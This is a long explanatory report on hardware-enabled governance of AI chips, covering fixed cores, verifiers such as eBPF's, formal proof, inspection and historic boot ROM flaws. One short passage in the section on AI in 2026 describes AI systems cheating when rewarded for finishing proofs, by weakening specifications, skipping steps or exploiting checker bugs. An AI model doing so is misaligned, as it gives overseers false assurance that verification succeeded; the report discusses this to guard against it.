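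3. When a new policy arrives, the core counts its signatures and also checks it against every stored restriction.
4. If the policy breaks a restriction, the core rejects it, even if every approver has signed.

Two months later Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged this "most likely not feasible" in early devices. They say it would need a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, so it would have to be right from the start. The language would have to be general enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what counts as a backdoor. They also doubt that approvers with the power to set rules would choose to give up any of that power.

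### Why no checker can judge every program

The core cannot contain a program that reads any proposed firmware and always decides correctly whether that firmware would ever report to an authority. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers questions about what a program does, rather than how its code is written. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all programs.

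No checker can correctly decide, for every possible firmware program, whether it will ever send a report. If such a checker existed, someone could write firmware that runs a copy of the checker on the firmware's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. The firmware would send a report if the verdict were "never reports" and send nothing if the verdict were "reports", so the checker would be wrong in both cases.

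Strictly, the theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real chip's memory is finite, so a checker could in principle examine every state, but the 128 KiB of working memory in OpenTitan's first chip has 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible states, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

A more useful approach is to give up on judging every program correctly and use a checker that accepts only programs it can show to be harmless. It will reject some harmless updates too, and developers will have to rewrite those in a form the checker can handle. Rice's theorem therefore makes it harder to restrict future rules, but not impossible.

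### Languages that leave out dangerous instructions

A narrow rule language makes policy updates easier to check. In the narrowest language, a policy is a short list of numbers. If the core permanently rejects any training cap below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, no update can use the cap to stop smaller runs, and the check is a single comparison. But this language couldn't express a rule that a model must pass an evaluation before export, which would need new code.

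A richer language could include arithmetic, comparisons and loops with a fixed maximum number of repetitions, but no instruction for sending data, so nobody would have to check whether a rule transmits logs. However, the program that carries out the rules would have to be in the fixed core, because otherwise approvers could sign a new version that added such an instruction.

Even then, a rule that sends nothing can force an owner to report. Petrie and colleagues discuss chips that run only after a trusted landmark, such as a server in a known place, answers their messages. The chips could send these messages anonymously, but whoever controls the landmark could refuse to answer anonymous ones. An authority could likewise issue operating licences only to owners who hand over their logs. To prevent this, the core would have to ban every rule that depends on a fresh file or message from outside.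 That would also rule out licences and expiring policies, so approvers can't both keep the power to force updates and fully guarantee that owners won't be forced to report.

Some restrictions can be defined exactly. For example, a designer could require that an outgoing message depend only on the chip's identity, its firmware version and a compute total. Others are much harder to define, such as Aarne and Petrie's example of a ban on rules that favour or disadvantage particular states. A limit on chips with a certain memory design looks neutral, but it would disadvantage one state if only that state used those chips.

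### Proof-carrying code

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee described proof-carrying code, which lets a small checker handle more complicated programs. The programmer supplies a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the recipient only has to check the proof, not trust the programmer. Finding a proof can take great skill or a lot of computing power, but checking it is mechanical, because each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of permitted inferences.

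A governance chip would leave the factory with a fixed proof checker and a fixed statement that every proof must establish. Approvers would attach a proof to each update, and the core would reject any update without a valid one. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the chip only has to check the proof and doesn't have to work out for itself whether the update satisfies the statement. The core would still reject a harmless update if nobody could find a proof for it.

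### The record of the eBPF verifier

Linux has used a cautious checker for more than ten years. Its eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) feature lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A harmful program there could take over the whole computer, so a verifier examines each one before it runs. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier checks the program's structure, then works through its possible paths symbolically, without running it. The program must access only the memory it has permission to use, and it must always finish.

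*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. The second record can fill only what the first leaves free, so together they never exceed 800 bytes. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting point and length separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600.

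Developers have to work around such limits. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes how the developers of the program BMC split it into seven parts to satisfy the verifier. Approvers of a governance chip could probably tolerate this extra work because they would issue few updates. In an emergency, though, rewriting an update might cause a dangerous delay.

Wrongly accepting a harmful program is worse. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025, mostly from records of kernel fixes. The verifier accounted for 520 of them, or about one a week. Many of these may not have been exploitable, and the collection contains some duplicates, but at least one was very serious.

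The vulnerability involved kernel functions that return either a memory address or zero. A program must not do arithmetic on the result until it has checked for zero. The verifier had a list of the value types this rule covered, but when Linux 5.8 introduced new types, the developers left one off the list. An attacker could copy a zero, add one to the copy, and then check the original. The verifier would then treat the copy as zero too, when it was actually one. The attacker could use this mismatch to read and write memory at will.

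A core that never changes can't acquire a flaw through a later feature, but its existing flaws can't be repaired either. Linux developers have had to repair their eBPF verifier constantly. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that the verifier more than doubled in size in four years and that formal proofs covered only parts of it. Żenczykowski (2025) proposed a kernel change, *bpf*, that would add a setting to block all new eBPF programs, because the verifier might never be fully secure. A maintainer refused, arguing that slow kernel updates on Android phones didn't justify a new setting. A verifier in a chip's fixed core would never receive updates at all.

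Even a verifier with no bugs enforces only the properties its designers defined. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in real programs that the eBPF verifier had accepted. One program exposed about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory with each file name it copied. The verifier could confirm that the destination had enough room, but not where the file name ended. A governance chip that checked only for memory safety could leak its owner's data in the same way.

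### Thirteen bugs in a smaller checker

Researchers have recently added proof-carrying code to eBPF so that its verifier rejects fewer safe programs. When the verifier can't show that an operation is safe, software outside the kernel looks for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel verifies it. The proof for the 800-byte example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this checker while writing a formal description of it. The checker accepted some steps without checking them. Another bug came from a rule about multiplication that is true for ordinary whole numbers but not for a computer's fixed-size ones. In 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, and the rule then produces a false statement. Because anything can be proved from a false statement, Cai and colleagues were able to use this bug to build a 13-step proof that the checker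 accepted for any program. If the fixed core of an AI chip had such a bug, approvers who knew about it could ignore every restriction on future policies for the life of the chip.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with computer-checked proofs that it accepts only valid reasoning, uses memory safely and always finishes in a reasonable time. The two largest proofs total about 65,000 lines, and AI tools helped write them. Keel typically needs about 13 kilobytes of memory, which would fit easily on OpenTitan's first chip, though the largest example needed 9.5 megabytes. Its guarantee still depends on the C compiler and on the part of the eBPF verifier that sets what each proof must show.

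Dalrymple predicted that AI would make this kind of verification require much less work. He also cited HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. Keel suggests that a small permanent checker that is correct from the start is now a realistic goal.

Defining the restrictions is still the hard part. Keel checks claims such as "this record ends by byte 800", but nobody has an equally exact way to state "this policy contains no backdoor". Petrie and colleagues therefore still seem right about broad restrictions in early devices. Narrow restrictions, such as a minimum compute cap or a fixed format for outgoing messages, look feasible.

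### Baseline rulesets

A chip that falls back to a baseline ruleset guarantees its owner some computing that no update can take away. Approvers can restrict an owner by withholding an update, but they can't stop the owner's computing entirely. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights.

Under one possible baseline, a chip could run anything as long as its cluster stayed within a small maximum size and had a slow connection to the outside. The authorities would give up little by allowing this, because people could get that much computing power from ordinary chips anyway. At 40% of their 8-bit rate, 16 B200s would take about 110 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

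The slow connection matters because an owner of 100,000 chips could otherwise link 6,250 clusters of 16 to train one model. With the usual training method, the clusters would have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself. For the largest Llama 3 model, one exchange at 1 megabyte a second would take more than nine days. That speed is ample for a chatbot's text but would carry only one or two video streams. The limit might also become too high, because researchers have developed training methods that exchange updates far less often.

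Petrie and Aarne suggest a baseline that slows the chip instead, but the right speed is hard to choose. An owner with 100,000 B200s running at a tenth of normal speed could still reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 64 days. At a hundredth of normal speed, it would take 21 months, but honest owners' chips would be almost useless.

Approvers could also sign specific workloads as permanently safe, such as a particular model running with particular safeguards. A hospital could then use that model without a licence. However, people might discover its dangers only years later, and nobody could then withdraw the approval.

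A flaw in any baseline would be very difficult to repair. Suppose the cluster-size check misses a second network port. The approvers can release a corrected version, and expiry would normally force owners to install it. But an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can let the current policy expire and fall back to the old baseline. Aarne and Petrie think baselines would be very challenging in early devices and might have to come later.

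### Rules that can only loosen

Another way to protect owners from new demands is to require each policy to allow everything the previous one allowed, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet. For a compute cap, the core only has to check that the new cap is at least as high as the old one. Comparing two arbitrary programs is harder, but a designer could write the policy as a list of permissions and let updates only add to it. The simplest ratchet is to make updates voluntary. The core then needs no check, because owners can install only the updates that benefit them.

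The drawback is that approvers can't tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger. They also can't add a licensing system later, force owners to install security fixes, or restore a rule they loosened by mistake.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a ratchet might suit the aftermath of a major AI incident, if governments agreed the risks were real but didn't know how large they were. The first chips would block all workloads above a moderate size, and updates would add exceptions for types of work that had proved safe. Approvers would still have some influence over owners who didn't update, because newer chips could be designed not to share advanced models with chips running old firmware.

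### Commitments for a fixed period

An owner might make a binding commitment to follow a rule for a year. Other parties can verify the commitment, but they don't gain any power to write rules for the owner. If the rule turns out to be a mistake, it expires at the end of that year.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that parties renew their commitments before the old ones run out. Suppose two states promise to renew three months early. If one doesn't, the other has three months to prepare while both are still bound. Making the first commitment is riskier, because the other state might not follow. The states could reduce this risk by taking turns, each binding only some of its chips at a time. If each had 100,000 chips and they alternated in steps of 10,000, neither would ever be ahead by more than 10,000 bound chips.

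This protects owners from outside rule-makers, but it works only for owners willing to commit. It also means that the owner gains by setting the clock forward instead of back, so signed clock corrections would need approval from the parties relying on the commitment.

### Verification without forced updates

Aarne and Petrie point out that the owner of a device that only verifies always knows what it is proving and can refuse, for example if the request is illegal. A government could still pass a law requiring proof, so the protection depends partly on the courts.

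The drawback is that if an agreement collapsed, every party would have unrestricted chips and could begin forbidden work at once. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to explore when two rival states would keep to an agreement. Cheating doesn't pay if:

*W* × (1 − *D*) × *P* < 1

*W* is the value of winning an AI race, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1. *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *P* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. With the suggested values of 1.5 for *W* and 0.1 for *D*, the agreement holds as long as *P* is below 74%. Between equal rivals, *P* would be about 50% if others noticed the cheating immediately, and higher if they took longer. If *W* is 2, the limit falls to 56%, so others would have little time to detect the cheating.

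Enforced rules can be less stable in this model. A state that found a way around them could race ahead while the rules still restricted its rivals' chips, which would increase *P*.

| Tool | What has to be permanent | Can approvers add restrictions later? | Can approvers force a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on future rules | Checker, definitions, stored restrictions | Yes, unless a stored restriction forbids it | Not to the checker |
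| Baseline ruleset | Baseline and the fallback to it | Yes, but the baseline stays available | Not to the baseline |
| Loosening-only rules | Comparison of old and new policies | No | No |
| Binding commitment | Rule and end date, until the term ends | Only if the owner agrees | Only if the owner agrees |
| Verification without forced updates | Root and device secret | No | No, but others can reject proofs from flawed versions |

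The column on what has to be permanent is mostly inferred, because the flexHEG papers don't specify circuits for these tools.

### The kill-switch objection

Some owners may reject any built-in control, however limited. In summer 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a data-centre chip designed for the Chinese market. According to a report of the meeting quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

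Nvidia denied this in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the post appeared in English and Chinese. Nvidia also opposed US proposals to require such controls, calling a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia accepted monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to use.

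The company's main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have had access to copies of its keys. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze published the chip's best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption but block the government's access by forging a 16-bit check value. This took about 65,000 attempts on average. Governments therefore also have reason to be wary of fixed controls, since users may be able to get around them.

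FlexHEG's proposers would answer part of the objection by making the design open source, whereas Clipper's encryption method was secret. Dalrymple's requirements also forbid any secret means of shutting down an owner's work. But openness doesn't remove the control, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence required for general use is effectively a remote off-switch.

Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure also has some merit, because requiring several signatures doesn't protect against a bug that every chip shares. Aarne and Petrie say it is difficult to rule out a firmware flaw that would let someone compromise large numbers of devices quickly.

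Aarne and Petrie, writing four months before Nvidia's statement, address similar fears about abuse. They would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal communication devices. This would exempt many of the products Nvidia lists, such as games consoles, but not data-centre chips that hospitals depend on. They also suggest that states add protections to their laws or constitutions, and that any one of several states be able to keep a chip licensed.

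Their final argument is that governments would adopt such a system only if they believed AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology. In that case governments would impose some form of oversight anyway, and flexHEG could make it more private and less dependent on one country. This gives an owner a reason to prefer flexHEG to harsher controls, but not to want controls at all.

Nvidia has since changed its position and made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. It will also send inspectors to check chips on site, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). These customers know about the monitoring, but they can refuse it only by giving up Nvidia's chips. Buyers of a flexHEG device with a published, compulsory ruleset would face much the same choice.

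## Checking the core before manufacture, and handling flaws found later

Nobody can correct a fixed core after manufacture, so its designers have to find its flaws beforehand. They can write an exact specification, prove that the design meets it, publish the design for review and pay experts to attack it. Inspectors can later cut open a few finished chips to check whether they match the design.

### Writing the specification

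A specification for the root might contain five statements:

1. The chip runs firmware only if enough current approvers have signed it.
2. It never runs firmware below the stored minimum version.
3. No firmware can read or infer the device secret.
4. The accelerator stays off until accepted firmware turns it on.
5. The chip accepts every update that meets the rules.

Without the last statement, a chip that never started would satisfy the whole specification.

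Writing down the core's rules can expose gaps and contradictions before anyone designs a circuit, but it can't show that the circuit will follow them. The rules can also be wrong. If they omit the limit on how far one update can raise the version counter, for example, a core could follow them perfectly and still reject every later release.

### The evidence for formal proof

A formal proof covers every input that the specification allows, including those nobody thought to test. For example, the 2009 paper on the seL4 microkernel reports that ordinary use and porting work had found 16 defects in the kernel's code before the main proof effort began, and that the proof uncovered another 144.

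The proofs now cover more than they did in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says users no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool checks its output at moderate optimisation levels. The seL4 project also reports a completed proof that the kernel enforces confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors.

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this approach on vehicles. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 and other verified components. In 2015 an attack team with access to one part of the helicopter's computer spent six weeks trying to reach the parts that controlled its flight, but couldn't.

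The attack team's failure can't establish Dalrymple's claim that software can be free of exploitable bugs. As Anderson pointed out, the result depends on the team's skill. The proofs are stronger evidence, but they covered only selected components and properties. Dalrymple also excludes supply-chain, electromagnetic and physical attacks from the claim, and is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against them.

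Nvidia provides evidence from accelerators themselves. Petrie and Aarne could only infer that it had verified some security code, but Nvidia has publicly discussed its methods. In 2018 it began trying out SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program has no buffer overflows and, with more work, that each function does what its written contract requires. In 2022 Nvidia security researchers Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic gave a conference talk on real vulnerabilities that can remain in software proved this way. A designer could reasonably copy Nvidia's method, but it wouldn't guarantee that the core is secure.

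### What proofs leave out

The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel holds only if the hardware works and about 1,200 lines of the kernel's start-up code are correct. A governance chip's root consists largely of start-up code, so it would need a proof that covers such code, which the seL4 proof did not.

The proof that seL4 keeps secrets is also limited. Trustworthy Systems notes that it doesn't cover timing channels, in which a program reveals a secret through how long it takes to run. This is a serious omission for a chip that holds a signing key. Researchers are working on proofs that include timing, but those proofs hold only on processors with special features.

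Engineers can also prove that a circuit executes its instructions correctly. Chipmakers put much more effort into this after 1994, when an error in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium led to a charge of $475 million, mostly for replacements. But such a proof covers only the circuit's logic, so it no longer describes what the chip is doing if an attacker disturbs the supply voltage and the processor skips an instruction. Only physical tests can show how well the chip withstands such an attack.

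A proof may also cover less than its announcement suggests. In October 2025 two companies announced that they had verified all the core "chips" (software components, not silicon) of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, later described the known limits of that work and further gaps found since.

### AI on both sides in 2026

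The main objection to formal proof used to be its cost, which AI has greatly reduced. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a system combining language models with older proof tools proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a later, larger effort in which its AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions. A full boot ROM on OpenTitan's first chip would hold only about 11,000 RISC-V instructions, so its size should no longer be an obstacle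 to verifying it.

However, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved only that the programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computer. This is a fairly weak property, because a boot ROM that accepted every signature could also have it.

Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal is closer to what a governance chip needs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove that the machine code of Signal's reference software has properties such as authentication and secrecy. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a small checking program verified them. People still have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which define the desired properties and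 describe how the processor behaves.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify the compiled bytes of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The people working with them still wrote instructions about three times as long as the paper. The proofs show that the kernel doesn't crash, but not that it always makes progress or that one program can't learn another's data. A chip's root needs both of the missing properties, since it has to accept valid updates and keep its secret.

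*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the bottleneck. AI is less reliable at writing specifications than at writing proofs. *BODHI* (2026) cites a benchmark of 245 tasks based on an operating system kernel, on which the best of 12 models wrote 55.1% of the specifications correctly on the first try. Newer models may well do better, but someone still has to judge whether the specified rules are right.

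An AI system rewarded for finishing a proof may also cheat. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) lists ways to do so, such as weakening a specification until it is trivial, inserting a command that skips a step, or exploiting a bug in the checker. The paper's design treats AI agents as untrusted but still relies on people to review the specifications. For a fixed core, reviewers from each approver should probably read every line of the specification and agree on its exact text before any agent starts work.

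AI has also become much better at finding flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that, in one run, an automated system found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user full control, and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs in four software libraries. In a logic bug, software breaks one of its own rules without necessarily crashing. Given only the source code, the model found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. When researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20 by review and 21 by attempting proofs. A precise specification therefore helps reviewers find bugs even if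 nobody completes a formal proof.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the same project found previously unknown bugs in Caliptra, the security block whose design NCC Group had audited in 2023. Any bugs in the ROM will stay in chips already made.

For most software, better bug-finding tools help defenders as well as attackers, because developers can use them too and release fixes. A fixed core's designers can use those tools only until manufacture, while attackers can keep using better ones for the life of the chip. Pogorelec reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the 21 bugs from source code alone, and Mythos 5.2, released about a year later, found 15. Some of that gain could be because the newer model saw the bugs in its training data, but a core built in 2028 will face stronger attackers in 2038. This makes proof more valuable for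 the core than for ordinary software, because a valid proof that an error can't occur stays valid however capable attackers become, as long as its assumptions hold.

### Open review and hired attackers

Open review lets people with different interests examine the specification, the circuits and the assumptions behind the proofs. Aarne and Petrie expect a patient, open process to produce a more secure chip than commercial development, in which firms hurry to release products and buyers can't judge their security.

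But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will look closely. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that went unfixed for 18 years in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The fix could take months to reach machines in use.

A deliberate weakness may be even harder to identify. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers that many people suspect the National Security Agency weakened on purpose. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the standard could have kept a secret way to predict its output. Nobody could tell from the published standard whether anyone had, and NIST withdrew it only in 2014. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require the designers to justify every choice in detail, so that an arbitrary constant would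 be grounds for objection.

Hired attackers can test what reviewers can't see on paper, such as whether a voltage disturbance gets past the signature check or whether the tamper response fires in time. Before manufacture, they can look for logic errors by running the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. But an FPGA reacts differently to heat and voltage than the final chip, so they also need test chips from the real production process. Aarne and Petrie add that researchers should later be able to obtain randomly chosen devices and earn rewards for breaking them. Successful attacks would show the designers what to fix in the next version.

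### Cutting open finished chips

Checking the design doesn't help if the factory makes something different. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the production machines to the approved design, testing every guarantee processor at a randomly chosen facility, and distributing finished devices to customers at random so that someone who slipped in a bad batch couldn't be sure of buying it.

They would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for thorough tests. Inspectors would trigger the self-disabling mechanism to check that it works and photograph the chip's layers in fine detail to compare them with the design. If a saboteur has altered 1,000 chips, the same formula as for spot checks on matrix products gives a 63% chance of choosing at least one of them. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote gives the right result but mistakenly describes the formula as the probability of choosing none.) They suggest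 photographing only some of the sampled chips to save money. If that were one in ten, the chance would fall sharply:

| Altered chips | Chance of sampling one, at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of photographing one, at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 7,100 | 99.9% | 51% |

The last row is the number of B200s that could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, so sampling works well against hidden training runs on that scale. It offers almost no protection against model theft, which, as Aarne and Petrie point out, may require only one compromised device.

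Inspectors also have to recognise an alteration when they photograph it. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with design files that differed from them in 40 places, and found 37 of the differences. The three they missed were all on the most advanced chip, which used a 28-nanometre process. Blackwell accelerators use a 4-nanometre-class process with much smaller features, so the same method would probably miss more. Some changes don't alter the visible wiring. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described ways to sabotage a circuit by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that ordinary imaging wouldn't show.

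A small core makes inspection easier. If it has about 14 million transistors, inspectors could photograph it at the highest resolution. But they would still have to make sure that no extra wire elsewhere on the chip bypassed the gate. A separate guarantee processor is easier to inspect than one inside the accelerator, though an attacker with access to the board can then reach the connection between the processor and the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some of the rules on an FPGA, whose regular structure makes physical changes easier to notice. A smaller fixed core would then need to protect the FPGA's configuration.

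### Flaws in boot code that nobody could change

Manufacturers have already sold hundreds of millions of devices with permanent flaws in their boot hardware. These are some of the best-documented cases:

| Device and year of disclosure | Component | Number of devices | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Xbox, 2002 | 512-byte boot ROM | About 24 million sold in all | None for consoles already sold |
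| Nintendo Switch, 2018 | Boot ROM of an Nvidia processor | About 18 million sold by March 2018 | None for consoles already sold |
| iPhone 4S to iPhone X, 2019 | Boot ROM of the main processor | Hundreds of millions | None, though later models lack the flaw |
| PCs with Intel chipsets, 2020 | Boot ROM of the Management Engine | Probably hundreds of millions | Partial, through firmware updates |
| NXP LPC55S69 microcontroller, 2021 | Hardware for patching the boot ROM | No public count | Partial, through the customer's own software |

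The Xbox shows the risk of relying on small size alone. Its boot ROM was only 512 bytes, far smaller than any realistic root for an AI chip, yet it contained a mistake. Microsoft replaced the code in later consoles, but the new version was also flawed because it used a cipher unsuited to the task. A proof that the code implemented the cipher correctly would not have revealed this flaw.

Proof would have been more useful for the iPhone and the Switch. Both had memory errors in code that received data over USB in a recovery mode, and a proof of memory safety rules out such errors. A designer could also avoid the risk by leaving USB out of the root. The flaws in the Intel and NXP chips came from how the code interacted with the hardware around it. A proof would have caught them only if its model of the hardware had been complete, and NXP's patching hardware didn't appear in the public documentation.

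These cases can't show how often boot code fails, because a ROM without a known flaw gets no attention. They also come mostly from commercial products whose makers published no complete proof. Even so, large companies with strong reasons to protect their boot code repeatedly failed to get it right, so a plan for a governance chip should assume that its core may have a flaw.

### How rival states could trust one core

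A state may distrust a core that its rival designed, even if the core passes every test. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could jointly review an existing open design or jointly create a new one. Existing designs are probably adequate for the processor and firmware, since outsiders can verify the logic later. The enclosure may need a new joint design, because physical defences are much harder to verify.

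States that can't cooperate that closely could each supply a processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes everything through two processors with the same specification, one from each bloc, and locks down if their outputs differ. A secret weakness in one processor is then useless unless the other has it too. A third country could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs weren't colluding.

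Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors from different manufacturers, with two votes out of three deciding what to do. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that each processor has an independent 1% chance of failing:

| Arrangement | Corrupt processors needed to allow forbidden work | Corrupt processors needed to stop permitted work | Chance that failures stop the device |
|---|---|---|---|
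| One processor | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| Three that vote | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |

Two processors protect against forbidden work but make sabotage easier, since either bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Voting fixes this in theory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that adding processors may increase the risk of sabotage by a single compromised one. This could happen if that processor could interfere with the accelerator directly instead of only voting.

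Independent failure is also a generous assumption. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each through a million tests. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Using processors from rival blocs should protect well against secret weaknesses, which the blocs have no reason to share. It should protect less well against honest mistakes, and it does not protect against an error in the common specification.

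The device also needs a circuit that compares the outputs, and both sides have to trust it. This comparator can be very small, which makes it realistic to prove it correct in full and inspect it closely. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Each processor would have its own key, so their signatures would differ even on identical text. The processors would therefore have to agree on the text before both signing it.

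Aarne and Petrie imagine the overhead rising from 5% to 10% and say this wouldn't be fatal to the proposal. But by their guesses about what developers would tolerate, 5% is about the most that regulation could justify, so 10% would need strong political support. Three processors might bring the overhead to 15% if each added 5%.

A cheaper alternative is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each wants an enclosure that its rival can't open. Aarne and Petrie reject this for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

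### What remains possible after a flaw

Some remedies leave the core unchanged, while others give someone the power to alter it. The table's last column is inferred from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | What it can achieve | Does it let someone change the core? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch memory | Corrects small errors in the boot code | Yes, if it accepts patches after sale |
| Replaceable second stage | Avoids or disables a faulty function after start-up | No, if the root still checks signatures |
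| Revoked device keys | Stops others from trusting the chip's statements | No |
| Restricted use | Limits the harm from chips that still obey licences | No |
| Physical inspection | Deters attacks that need access to the chip | No |
| Replacement | Removes the flaw | Yes, for whoever supplies or installs the new core |

Patch memory holds a few corrections that the processor uses in place of faulty ROM instructions. The Nintendo Switch's processor had patch memory, but the factory locked it before sale, so Nintendo could correct new consoles but not the ones people already owned. Locking the memory before sale is safer for a governance chip, because nobody can later use a patch to remove the signature check.

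If the memory stays open, requiring k-of-n signatures for each patch protects against a single thief, but the approvers can still remove restrictions on themselves. Hardware meant for repairing the ROM can also become a way to undermine it, as happened with the NXP chip. A designer could instead provide fuses that permanently turn off particular functions, such as one of two signature schemes. The approvers could then retire a broken scheme but couldn't add code. The last working scheme would need protection, or a saboteur could turn it off and disable the chip.

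A replaceable second stage, such as OpenTitan's ROM_EXT, is the most useful remedy for flaws that appear after the signature check. It can change the chip's settings or stop firmware from using a faulty circuit. It can't help if an attacker takes control before it starts, as was possible on the iPhone and the Switch. The second stage should start only after the core has locked away the device secret.

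Revoking a device key requires no access to the chip. The body that keeps the list of public keys marks the key as invalid, and everyone else stops accepting its signatures. This works well if an attacker has stolen only a few keys. If a flaw exposes the keys of every chip in a generation, revoking them all also prevents honest owners from proving anything with their keys. In 2020, Positive Technologies warned of a similar problem with Intel's flaw, because a whole generation of chipsets shared one important key.

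Revocation doesn't stop a chip from computing. To stop or limit its use, the approvers could refuse to license the affected chips, or license them only for small clusters or sites with inspectors. These limits depend on the gate, so they fail if the flaw lets an owner open it. Other states would then have to rely on law, inspection and the threat of retaliation.

Inspection works better against attacks that need a physical connection than against attacks over the network, which leave no broken seals. Exploiting the flaws in the iPhone and the Switch required a physical connection, and seals and cameras could deter that in a data centre. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that devices record when they are off, so that owners have to explain any gap in which someone might have tampered with a chip.

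Only replacing the hardware can fully fix a flaw in the ROM, and the cost depends on where the core is. If it is part of the accelerator, replacing 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $40,000 each would cost $4 billion. Waiting for newer generations to replace them would take years. A core in the server's plug-in management module would be far cheaper to replace, but an owner could also swap the module for a compromised one. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise each exchange, register the new device's key, and confirm that the old module is destroyed.
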